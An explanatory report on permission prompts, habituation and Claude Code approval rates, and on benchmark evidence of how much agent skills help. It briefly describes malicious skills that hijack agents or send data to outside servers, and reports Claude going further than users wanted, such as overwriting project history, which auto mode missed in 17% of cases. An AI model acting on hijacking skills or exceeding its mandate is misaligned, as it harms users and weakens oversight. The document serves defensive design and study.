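Reading the permission list often didn't help. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. In the interviews, 9 of 25 people knew whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Vague headings caused much of the confusion. Android put the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app make calls.

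Five of the 25 people interviewed did know about permissions and understood most of the ones on their own phones. Felt, Ha and colleagues suggest that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. This would work less well for skills, because most listings in ClawHub have no stars or comments.

### Requests at the moment of use

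In 2015, Android 6.0 moved requests for the most sensitive permissions from installation to when an app first needs them. Someone who has just pressed a "record" button can easily see why the app needs the microphone.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, found that in 75% of cases where an app used something that required permission, the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. They gave 36 people modified phones that logged each permission request and sometimes took a screenshot. Over a week, the phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day.

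Participants then reviewed a sample of the requests. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests that came with a screenshot. The most common reason was that the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant said. Participants wanted to block 43% of the requests from apps in the background, compared with 29% from apps they could see.

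A phone can't realistically ask for permission every time an app wants sensitive data. Apps obtained such data, mostly locations, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds. Asking only the first time doesn't work well either, because a person who lets a map app see their location while driving may not expect it to keep checking once the phone is back in their pocket. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) therefore proposes a system that learns each user's preferences and asks again only when the circumstances have changed.

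In 2020, Android 11 added a simpler option that lets users allow an app to use their location, microphone or camera "only this time", after which the app has to ask again. A one-time grant limits how long a mistaken approval lasts, but it means more prompts. The field study predates this option, so it couldn't measure whether people use it well. For skills, the equivalent would be letting the agent load a skill for one job without keeping it.

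### Warnings that people heed

People pay more attention to some browser warnings than you might expect from the Android results. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million warnings during normal browsing. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite a warning.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
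| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't establish a secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The accuracy of the warnings may explain part of the difference between the rows. Almost all malware and fake-site warnings were correct, while connection warnings often appeared because a harmless website was badly configured. By the rough estimate in the previous section, only about one in 43 warnings from the best skill scanner would be right in a real registry. Users who saw all of those warnings would soon have good reason to ignore them.

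Warning design also matters, but it explains only part of the gap between the two browsers. Chrome didn't let users bypass connection warnings on certain important sites, which could explain up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that when Google tried a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, users heeded it 44% of the time.

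They then designed a new warning for Chrome. The old text was about security certificates. The new text began "Attackers might be trying to steal your information" and required only a sixth-grade reading level. The button for returning to safety was bright blue, and users had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing. The share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. However, surveys showed that people still didn't understand the threat much better than before.

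Design can therefore lead people to a safer choice even when they don't understand it, but only if the designer knows which choice is safer. Leaving a suspicious website is nearly always safer, but whether to refuse a skill depends on how good the skill is, so a prompt that steers everyone towards refusing would also block useful skills. Such a prompt would suit a skill in which a reliable scan has found a serious fault.

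Users rarely open extra detail placed behind a link. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of connection warnings, and Akhawe and Felt recorded no Firefox users opening "Technical Details". If the most important fact about a skill is that it sends files to an outside server, the prompt should state that in its main text.

Prompts can also slow people down. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested prompts that drew attention to the most important information. Some of these prompts briefly blocked the risky option. According to Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, these small hurdles improved people's decisions about installing software.

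### How repetition weakens a prompt

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. A warning that kept changing its appearance held people's attention better.

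Habituation can also spread to prompts that people have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, they had to click to dismiss a small box showing their score. A realistic security prompt replaced this box after the first picture for some people and after the fifteenth for others, who had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

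One security prompt requested access to the person's location and looked much like the score box. About 25% of people accepted it after one picture, compared with about 46% after 15. For a prompt to install a browser extension, which looked slightly less similar, the rate rose from about 25% to 39%, although this increase was only just statistically significant. Acceptance of two prompts that looked very different from the score box did not rise significantly. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the results, because people took as long to respond to a picture of a yellow duck after 15 rounds as after one.

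This matters for skills because agents already show many other prompts. Suppose a developer approves 100 commands a day and the agent asks to install one new skill a week. That request would arrive among about 500 others. If it uses the same box and "Yes" button, the developer may approve even the first one out of habit.

### Approval rates in coding agents

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. But many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts:

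- 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.
- 62% of users have turned them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- As of June 2026, 48% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had a rule that allowed practically any command.

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users don't interrupt the agent much more often, so watching it work replaces little of the lost review.

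Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

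The true rate for people doing their own work may be higher than 13.6%, because the testers were working in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not harm them. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. In those studies, 55% to 80% of people ignored Firefox warnings, while only 33% ignored a similar warning in normal browsing. In one study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode works better than prompts. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because it fits the earlier research on habituation.

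Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Plans appear less often than commands, and they concern something the user knows about, which is what they want done. Many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that the same people will read a request and refuse it if it concerns something they can judge. A request to install a skill could be more like a plan than a command if it explained what the agent would do differently.

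No published experiments appear to test whether people can spot a bad skill or understand what an ordinary one will make their agent do. The nearest evidence is about single commands and browser extensions. A skill may be easier to judge than a command because it is written in ordinary language, or harder because it is longer and its effects depend on later tasks.

Users of auto mode would usually leave the decision to software, which could also miss a harmful skill. The part that checks actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files the agent reads, so it could check whether the user had asked for a skill but not what the skill's instructions were. A separate check scans files for attempts to hijack the agent, but it may have trouble telling harmful skills from harmless ones because both contain instructions for the agent.

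In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, auto mode might treat "do whatever you need to finish this" as permission to install a stranger's skill. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

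### Extension updates

Browser extensions, like skills, can change after the user has approved them. Chrome normally updates extensions automatically, but if a new version needs a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. For example, if an update to a calculator extension requests access to every page the user visits, the extension stops working until the user agrees. Approval in pnpm, by contrast, covers all later versions of a package.

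Chrome's rule has a gap that would be much larger for skills. An extension that already has permission to read every page can start sending those pages to an advertiser without a new permission request, because its permissions haven't changed. Most skills don't declare any permissions, so a harness that copied the rule would have nothing to compare, even if someone edited a sentence in SKILL.md to make the agent send its reports to a different address.

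Disabling the extension also gives people who rely on it every day a strong reason to accept the new permission just to get it working again. None of these studies measured how often people accept in that situation.

### Where the comparison with apps fails

Android enforces its permissions, so an app without permission to read text messages can't read them. A skill uses the agent's own access, so it has no separate permissions for the harness to refuse. A user who approves a skill for formatting invoices has no simple way to deny it access to email while letting the agent keep that access.

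A harness could restrict the whole agent while the skill's text is in its context. It couldn't restrict only the actions the skill caused, because it can't reliably identify which instruction led the model to act. Restricting the whole agent would sometimes interfere with other parts of the job. For example, if the user wanted the agent to format an invoice and email it to a client, the agent would have to unload the skill before sending the email. The safest way to do that would be to start a fresh context.

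Phone prompts and find-skills also differ in who writes the request. On a phone, the operating system writes most of the text, and the app's developer can add only a short explanation. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an iPhone study in which people were significantly more likely to grant requests that included this explanation. With find-skills, the agent chooses the skill, describes it and asks for permission to install it. The agent has a task to finish and may be relying on the skill author's own description. If that description is misleading, the agent may repeat it in a well-explained request without detecting the problem.

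The harness should therefore write the factual part of the request from the skill's files and its own records. The agent could still explain why it requested the skill, in a separate part of the prompt marked as the agent's opinion.

People can notice when an app requests access that doesn't fit its purpose, and this ability carries over to skills. The participant with the alarm clock didn't need technical knowledge to find its request for a location strange. Likewise, most users could tell that a skill for formatting citations shouldn't need their email password. A prompt that shows a skill's purpose next to the access it would use gives them a chance to notice a mismatch.

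### When to ask about a skill

The evidence favours using few prompts and making them look different from routine ones. A harness could let the agent load most skills without asking, within limits the user has already set, and prompt the user only when a skill needs something beyond those limits, such as a new website, a password or a folder the user hasn't shared.

About 6% of the skills examined in *Beyond Maliciousness* could both read credentials and send data over the network. If a harness asked for approval only for skills like these, a person whose agent installed 50 typical skills would see about three prompts instead of 50. That is few enough to read properly, especially if each prompt names the credential and where the data would go. The harness would still have to enforce access limits on the other 47, since some would turn out to need more access than the scan had found.

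Prompts about access wouldn't catch the faulty conversion script in the overnight example, or a text-only skill that made the agent better at something dangerous. The harness or the registry would still have to test what skills do.

Approval should also lapse when a skill changes significantly. For example, a user might approve a skill that reads receipts from one folder and fills in an expense form. The author later corrects a spelling mistake, then releases another version that uploads the receipts to a web service. Asking about both updates would teach the user to click "Yes" without reading the prompt. The harness could install the correction automatically if it compared the files and found that only the spelling had changed. It should ask again before installing the version that uploads receipts, and show the new web address.

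The harness could keep using the version the user approved until they answer, unless that version has a known security flaw. This would let the user refuse the update without losing anything they already had.

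## How much skills help when they are handed to the agent

Like SkillTester, the studies below compare an agent's performance with and without a skill. The researchers supply the skill, so the agent doesn't have to search for one. The results range from large average gains to small losses, depending heavily on how the researchers chose the skills and the tasks.

### SkillsBench

SkillsBench, which includes the flood task described earlier, pairs each of its 87 tasks with skills written by people. For the latest version, Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. Every run began in a fresh copy of the same environment, with instructions that never named a skill. In the runs with skills, the agent decided whether to load them. A program then checked the result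 against fixed tests.

The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands harness.

The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, possibly because OpenHands has built-in skills. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reports that 48 built-in skills appeared in four of the six OpenHands "no-skill" runs whose prompts the benchmark's maintainers extracted.

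| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
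| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data. In one task, agents had to write a program that creates Excel pivot tables. They usually loaded the data correctly but failed to create the tables. A skill with step-by-step instructions raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 40.7%. The figures for media and cybersecurity are less certain than the others because those fields have few tasks.

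Skills raise pass rates by about the same amount on average in the latest version of SkillsBench as in an earlier one, but pass rates with and without skills are now higher. Jiang and colleagues cite the earlier version, in which skills raised the mean pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. The tasks changed as well as the models, so the higher baseline doesn't measure how much models have improved.

Pass rates fell with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, by 7.4 points at most. Zhang and Long caution against concluding that skills do harm on those 13, because with three runs per condition, a loss on a single task is detectable only if it exceeds roughly 24 to 30 points. In their own analysis of 83 tasks, 30 showed statistically significant gains and none a significant loss. Still, some harm seems to be real. They picked out the agent-task pairings where skills appeared to hurt, then scored them on runs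 they had set aside. The scores were still 6.9 points lower with skills.

### Normalised gain

An agent that already passes 90% of tasks can gain at most 10 points. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieved:

normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 46.8% of the time without skills and 66.5% with them, so its normalised gain was:

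(66.5 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37%

The skills eliminated 37% of Codex's failures. GLM 5.1 gained six points more than Codex but started from only 32.7%, so its normalised gain was almost the same, at 38.1%. The mean normalised gain across all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

Normalised gain can make a small change look large when the baseline is high. An agent that improves from 96% to 98% has a normalised gain of 50%, although it gained only two percentage points. Normalised gain is best read alongside the gain in percentage points.

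### Whether the skills give away the answers

One possible criticism of SkillsBench is that its skills nearly give away the solutions. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring skills to cover a whole class of problems and to come from public repositories or the contributor's earlier experience. An automated check rejected skills that contained a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands. A maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes reviewing each submission that passed the automated checks. Of 400 submissions, 87 were accepted.

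These checks look for answers, but a skill can also reveal an unstated grading rule. Zhang and Long compared the instructions, skills and grading programs and found three tasks where this happened. One asks for the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. The distance depends on the map projection, which the skill specifies but the instructions don't. Zhang and Long tried three methods, which all identified the same earthquake but gave distances from about 3,553 to 4,153 km, and only the skill's method passed. The flood task's instructions similarly leave out the definition of a flood, which its skill provides.

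Skills raised scores on these three tasks by an average of 68.4 points. Excluding these tasks lowers the mean gain in Zhang and Long's data from 17.6 to 15.3 points, so these hidden rules explain only a small part of the benefit. But the audit left for later the two tasks with the next largest gains, including one where Li and colleagues measured a rise from 1.9% to 94.4%.

Zhang and Long don't accuse contributors of tailoring skills to the grader. In the third task, the skill advises recalculating a spreadsheet before saving it, which is good practice, and the grader happened to depend on it. Real jobs also have unstated conventions, so a skill that supplies one can be useful. But an agent that passes only because it learned the convention may already have been able to do the rest of the task.

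### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In one session, they told an agent to read the task and write a skill for it, but not to solve the task directly. In a second session, an agent attempted the task with only that skill. All three combinations they tested did worse with these skills than with no skills.

| Combination | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
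|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points, only partly because they gave bad advice. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never mentioned the skills at all. In at least one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the time the agent needed for the task.

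When agents did use their own skills, mistakes in those skills could carry over into the results. One skill stated without qualification that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres, and the agent that followed it calculated a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill for that task included a warning against this assumption. The maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well, so part of the measured loss was due to strict grading.

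Agents do much better if they can test a skill and revise it. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks in Codex. It passed 45.5% of the time without skills and 42.9% with skills it had written in one go. In their method, an agent studied runs that used a skill, tried up to four revisions and had a separate reviewer check each one. The pass rate with the resulting skills was 60.7%, higher than the 56.4% for human-curated skills.

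That result shows that an agent can write useful skills when it has an automatic grader to learn from. It is weaker evidence about agents that write skills during ordinary work, where there is usually no grader. The method also produced a separate skill for each task, using an average of 8.7 million input tokens per skill.

### Weaker results for public skills

For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first chose 98 public software-engineering skills from a marketplace's leaderboard, then used a model to write ten coding assignments for each, based on the procedures the skill claimed to cover. Each of four combinations of model and harness attempted every assignment once with the skill and once without it. They passed an average of 76.9% of tests with skills and 76.6% without.

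Four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable directional effect. Some of those 92 may have had a small effect that ten assignments per skill were too few to reveal. Some of the six apparent effects could also be due to chance. At the 5% significance level that Han and colleagues used, a test of 98 skills that did nothing would flag about five of them.

The most convincing of the six is a skill for managing a program's settings with a library called Viper. It raised the share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3%, with gains in all four combinations. Agents used the library expected for the assignments in all 40 runs with the skill, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without it. A few skills can therefore help a lot even when the average effect is close to zero, and these exceptions are more important than the average for predicting what an agent could do after its model's release.

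In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) introduced WebDev-Skills-Bench, which tests skills for building websites. They matched 31 public skills to 50 projects by hand and tested the 117 suitable pairs with four models. With two attempts allowed per task, average pass rates were 1.3 to 4.2 points lower when the models had the skills. Between 17% and 36% of the pairs improved, depending on the model, and token use rose by at least 72%. The losses need some caution because the smallest was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4 differed from one another by about as much as the largest loss.

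In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 180 runs of an agent on 15 offensive security exercises with four levels of written guidance. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of runs with the least guidance and 86.7% with the most. The 8.9-point difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. SkillsBench's average gain falls within that range, so the study can't show that skills are less useful in security. The guidance also predated the common skill format, and the agent received all of it at the start instead of loading what it needed.

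*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies by number of skills, found gains for every model. The researchers, who work for Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry, generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills and tested 19 combinations of model and harness. Overall scores rose by 5.5 to 22.1 points, but half of each score measured whether the agent followed the preferences in the skill.

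Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most. Its score for following the skill's instructions rose from 49.0 to 85.9, while its score for completing the task rose only from 89.8 to 97.0. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agent with the skill, since the other agent can't know the preferences set out in the skill. Another limitation is that a model did the grading. The study is good evidence that skills change how agents work, but weaker evidence that they let agents do things they otherwise couldn't.

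### Why the results differ

Differences in how well the skills fit the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. SkillsBench's reviewers rejected tasks if skills made no measurable difference. They also chose skills from the top quarter for quality, with an average score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The 16.6-point gain therefore applies to good skills on tasks that call for them. Han and colleagues tested popular skills on tasks within their stated scope.

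A skill can cover the right subject and still make an agent perform worse. In one of Han and colleagues' assignments, the agent had to put four files in a folder named `ci/`. The skill contained a template for almost exactly that kind of file, but the template used a different location. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 tests. With it, the model copied the template's location and passed two.

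Whether a skill helps also depends on the agent. A skill for a JavaScript testing tool raised the score of GPT-5.4 mini in Codex by 41.3 points, mainly because it led the agent to install the missing tool and run its tests. The other three combinations of model and harness usually did both without the skill and gained no consistent benefit from it. When Han and colleagues kept the same model, Kimi K2.6, and changed the harness, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting. Yang and Fan found almost no correlation between a skill's effect on one model and its effect on another. A registry's single ranking of skills is therefore a poor guide to which ones will help a particular agent.

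Headroom, the room an agent has to improve, only partly explains why skills helped less in SWE-Skills-Bench than in SkillsBench. The agents in SWE-Skills-Bench already passed 76.6% of tests without skills, so they had much less to gain. But if they had matched SkillsBench's average normalised gain, 25.5% of the possible improvement, they would have improved by about six points, not 0.3. The comparison is rough because one benchmark averages the share of tests passed and the other counts whole tasks. Headroom matters a lot in the security exercises, where the 8.9-point spread is a normalised gain of 40%, higher than the SkillsBench average, although it represents only four more successes in 45 runs.

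Long prompts can also distract a model. Yang and Fan measured this by replacing each skill with an irrelevant one of about the same length. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 3.3 points with the irrelevant skill, compared with 4.2 with the matching one. Qwen3 Coder was also sensitive to length. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost less than a point with the irrelevant skill, so the skills' content seems to have caused most of their losses.

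Yang and Fan put the full SKILL.md into the prompt for every task, while agents in SkillsBench could ignore skills they didn't need. But automatic loading isn't always worse. On SkillsBench tasks, Liu and colleagues found that Claude passed 55.4% of the time when they loaded the curated skills for it and 51.2% when it chose which to load. Automatic loading seems to help if someone has already made sure that the skill suits the task.

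Chacko and colleagues propose that skills add less when an agent's tools give it clear and immediate feedback. An agent that sees exactly why a command failed can correct itself without a written procedure. This might help explain why software engineering has one of the smallest gains from skills in SkillsBench. But models also know more about programming than about most specialist fields, which would produce the same pattern. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that their result could come from a high baseline instead of good feedback. They suggest testing this by giving agents the same tasks with either structured tool results or raw text, and checking whether skills help more with raw text.

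A skill can also help by giving the agent feedback it had been missing. The testing skill helped GPT-5.4 mini by getting it to run tests and respond to the errors.

### Results on newer models

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. The main evidence on a newer model comes from Tao and colleagues, who found that human-curated skills raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate by 10.9 points, a normalised gain of 20%. The pass rate rose by about 17 points in both cybersecurity and natural science, but by only 1.4 points in office work. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because Tao and colleagues used fewer tasks and counted any score above zero as a pass.

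It isn't clear whether skills help less as models improve. In SkillsBench's OpenHands runs, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points from skills, less than the 11.1 points the older Opus 4.7 gained. But MiniMax's newer M3 gained 23.3 points, more than the 16.8 points the older M2.7 gained.

In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to run the comparison on some of the strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They will test every model in the same four harnesses and separate the effect of the agent's skills from that of its memory of earlier runs. They describe the gain from curated skills as an upper bound, because a person has already decided which skill is relevant. Their November 2026 paper presents the design and four research tasks in biology and materials science, but no results yet.

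## How much skills help when the agent finds them itself

Most studies give the agent skills that someone has already chosen. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the most direct test of what an agent gains when it chooses for itself. They tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three attempts at each, and made the conditions less favourable one step at a time.

### From supplied skills to an open search

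Liu and colleagues first gave the agent the curated skills for each task and told it to load them all. Next, they let it choose which to load. They then mixed in other skills that a search had returned for the same task, making five skills in total. After that, they supplied no skills and had the agent search their library of about 34,000, which included the curated ones. Finally, they removed the curated skills from the library, leaving only skills that weren't written for these tasks.

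The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

| Condition | Pass rate | Gain over no skills (points) | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, all loaded | 55.4% | 20.0 | 100% |
| Curated skills, agent chooses | 51.2% | 15.8 | 79% |
| Curated skills mixed with others | 43.5% | 8.1 | 40.5% |
| Agent searches, curated skills in the library | 40.1% | 4.7 | 23.5% |
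| Agent searches, no curated skills in the library | 38.4% | 3.0 | 15% |
| No skills | 35.4% | | |

The gain in the last search condition was therefore 3 points (38.4 − 35.4), or 15% of the possible 20 (55.4 − 35.4). Three points is about eight extra successes in 252 attempts, so chance could explain much of the gain.

The other two models did slightly worse with the skills they found than with none. Kimi K2.5 fell from 21.8% to 19.8%, and Qwen3.5 from 20.5% to 19.7%. These differences are also small enough to be chance, so the results are better evidence that the skills didn't help than that they did harm. Both models gained when the library contained the curated skills, Kimi by 11.7 points and Qwen by 6.2.

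Whether anyone has published a skill for the job determines which search condition is closer to real use. In November, Chen and colleagues counted more than 100 times as many skills on SkillsMP alone as this library held. A collection that large is more likely to contain a suitable skill, but the skill is also harder to find.

### Loading, finding and adapting

Claude's score fell 17 points between the best condition and the last search condition, and it lost 11.9 of those points before it had to search. The agent sees only the skills' names and descriptions at first, and often fails to open a skill that would help. Claude loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when it had no others to choose from, and in 31% when Liu and colleagues mixed in other skills.

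Loading more skills doesn't always raise an agent's pass rate. Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs with curated skills, compared with 62% for Claude. But Kimi's pass rate was about the same whether it chose which skills to load (38.9%) or had to load all of them (38.5%).

An agent that searches for skills can also fail by not finding the right one, since even the best search method left about a third of the curated skills out of its first five results.

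An agent that finds only loosely related skills also has to adapt them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that involves converting laboratory results to common units. The public skill that ranked first for relevance converts medical units, but only if the agent already knows which unit each value is in. The agent had to work out the units itself, remove incomplete records and tidy the number formats. The skill that ranked second covered most of this work.

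Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring skills that don't fit. When the library had no curated skills, Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen.

Removing the curated skills from the library lowered Claude's score by only 1.7 points. This small drop doesn't show how much a well-matched skill can help, because Claude was already failing to find or open many of the curated skills before they were removed.

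### Rewriting what the search returns

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost gain by letting the agent rewrite the skills it had found. They call this query-specific refinement, and the agent does it before the real attempt.

1. It reads the task and all the skills it has found.
2. It tries to solve the task and judges its own answer, without access to the grader.
3. It considers which skills helped and which misled it.
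4. It writes new skills for this task, combining the useful parts and leaving out the rest.

One task required splitting a neural network's calculations across several processors. The agent found one skill on dividing the network and another on writing custom training calculations. Without refinement, it loaded only the first, and its program failed on more than one processor. With refinement, it merged the two skills and passed every test.

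These are Claude's pass rates with and without refinement:

| Test | No skills | Skills as found | Skills rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the library | 35.4% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| SkillsBench, no curated skills in the library | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and nobody wrote skills for it. The 7.8-point gain there is the study's best evidence that an agent can benefit from public skills it finds. Kimi gained 9.6 points on the benchmark and Qwen gained 4.4.

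Refinement did not help Claude on SkillsBench when the curated skills were removed from the library, even though it raised the share of runs in which Claude loaded a skill from 16% to 61%. This is probably because the retrieved skills were worse to begin with. A model rated how well they covered each task on a scale of 1 to 5, and Claude's averaged 3.5 in this condition, compared with about 4.0 in the other two. An agent can also misjudge the skills it finds. When the library included the curated skills, refinement lowered Kimi's pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7%.

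Part of the benefit may come from the practice attempt rather than the skills. The reported results don't include an agent that made the same practice attempt without skills, so they don't separate the two effects.

### A rerun, and some cheaper searches

In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both methods and ran them on 89 SkillsBench tasks with Qwen3.5 in a different harness, OpenHands. Their scores give partial credit for each task, so they are higher than ordinary pass rates. They used the same library of about 34,000 skills, including the curated ones.

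| Method | Score | Cost of the 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.2% | $27.41 |
| SkillSeek's standard search | 40.9% | $27.54 |
| Agent searches | 41.7% | $39.43 |
| Agent searches and rewrites | 44.2% | $51.30 |

The gains from searching (6.5 points) and from searching and rewriting (9.0) are close to the 6.2 and 10.3 points that Liu and colleagues found for Qwen. But one plain keyword search scored 42.0%, and SkillSeek matched the 44.2% when it used a different small model to rank the results. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent found many more of the curated skills when it ran the search itself, yet here running the search hardly affected how many tasks it completed.

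Most of these gaps are too small to rank the methods, because each score comes from a single run. The standard SkillSeek search scored 40.9% in this comparison but 36.0%, barely above the score with no skills, when the researchers ran more tasks in parallel.

In *SkillFlow*, Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos (2025) tested a skill search run by Vercel, the publisher of find-skills. GPT-5 mini passed 9.2% of 65 SkillsBench tasks with no skills, 9.7% with Vercel's search results, 16.4% with the researchers' own search and 19.5% with the curated skills. Comparing the two searches isn't fair, because the researchers' library contained the curated skills and Vercel's did not. But Vercel's result is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found when they removed the curated skills.

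SkillFlow's results on Terminal-Bench were less encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues. GPT-5 mini passed 34.8% of tasks with no skills, 32.6% with Vercel's search and 31.8% with SkillFlow's. None of the differences was statistically significant. The agent opened SkillFlow's suggestions on 70% of the tasks, so it wasn't simply ignoring them.

A poor search may add nothing. In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills found by matching keywords in their titles never did better than irrelevant skills of similar length. Supplying the one skill that a task needed helped decisively, but only when the model lacked the knowledge.

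Search works much better when every task has one clear match. *Skill2Query* (2026) used 747 questions from TheoremQA, a benchmark that requires applying theorems, and each question had a single correct skill. Adding the top search result to the prompt raised three models' accuracy by 3.3 to 8.6 points. With the best searches, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus came within 0.6 points of their accuracy when given the correct skill.

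### SkillNet's open library

Many real jobs need several skills that work together. In *SkillNet*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 159 tasks they built from public skills. Most of the tasks required the agent to combine skills. When agents had to search a library of more than 2,000 skills instead of being given the correct ones, performance fell on both easy and hard tasks, but more on the hard ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to agents finding only some of the relevant skills or none at all.

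A separate test, in which agents only had to choose the skills, supports that explanation. On average, the agents selected the complete set for 18.8% of tasks, while the search model trained for the SkillRet benchmark returned it for 59.1%. The comparison favours the search model, because it could return ten skills while the agents picked about four. Even so, it suggests that a better search could have found many of the missing skills.

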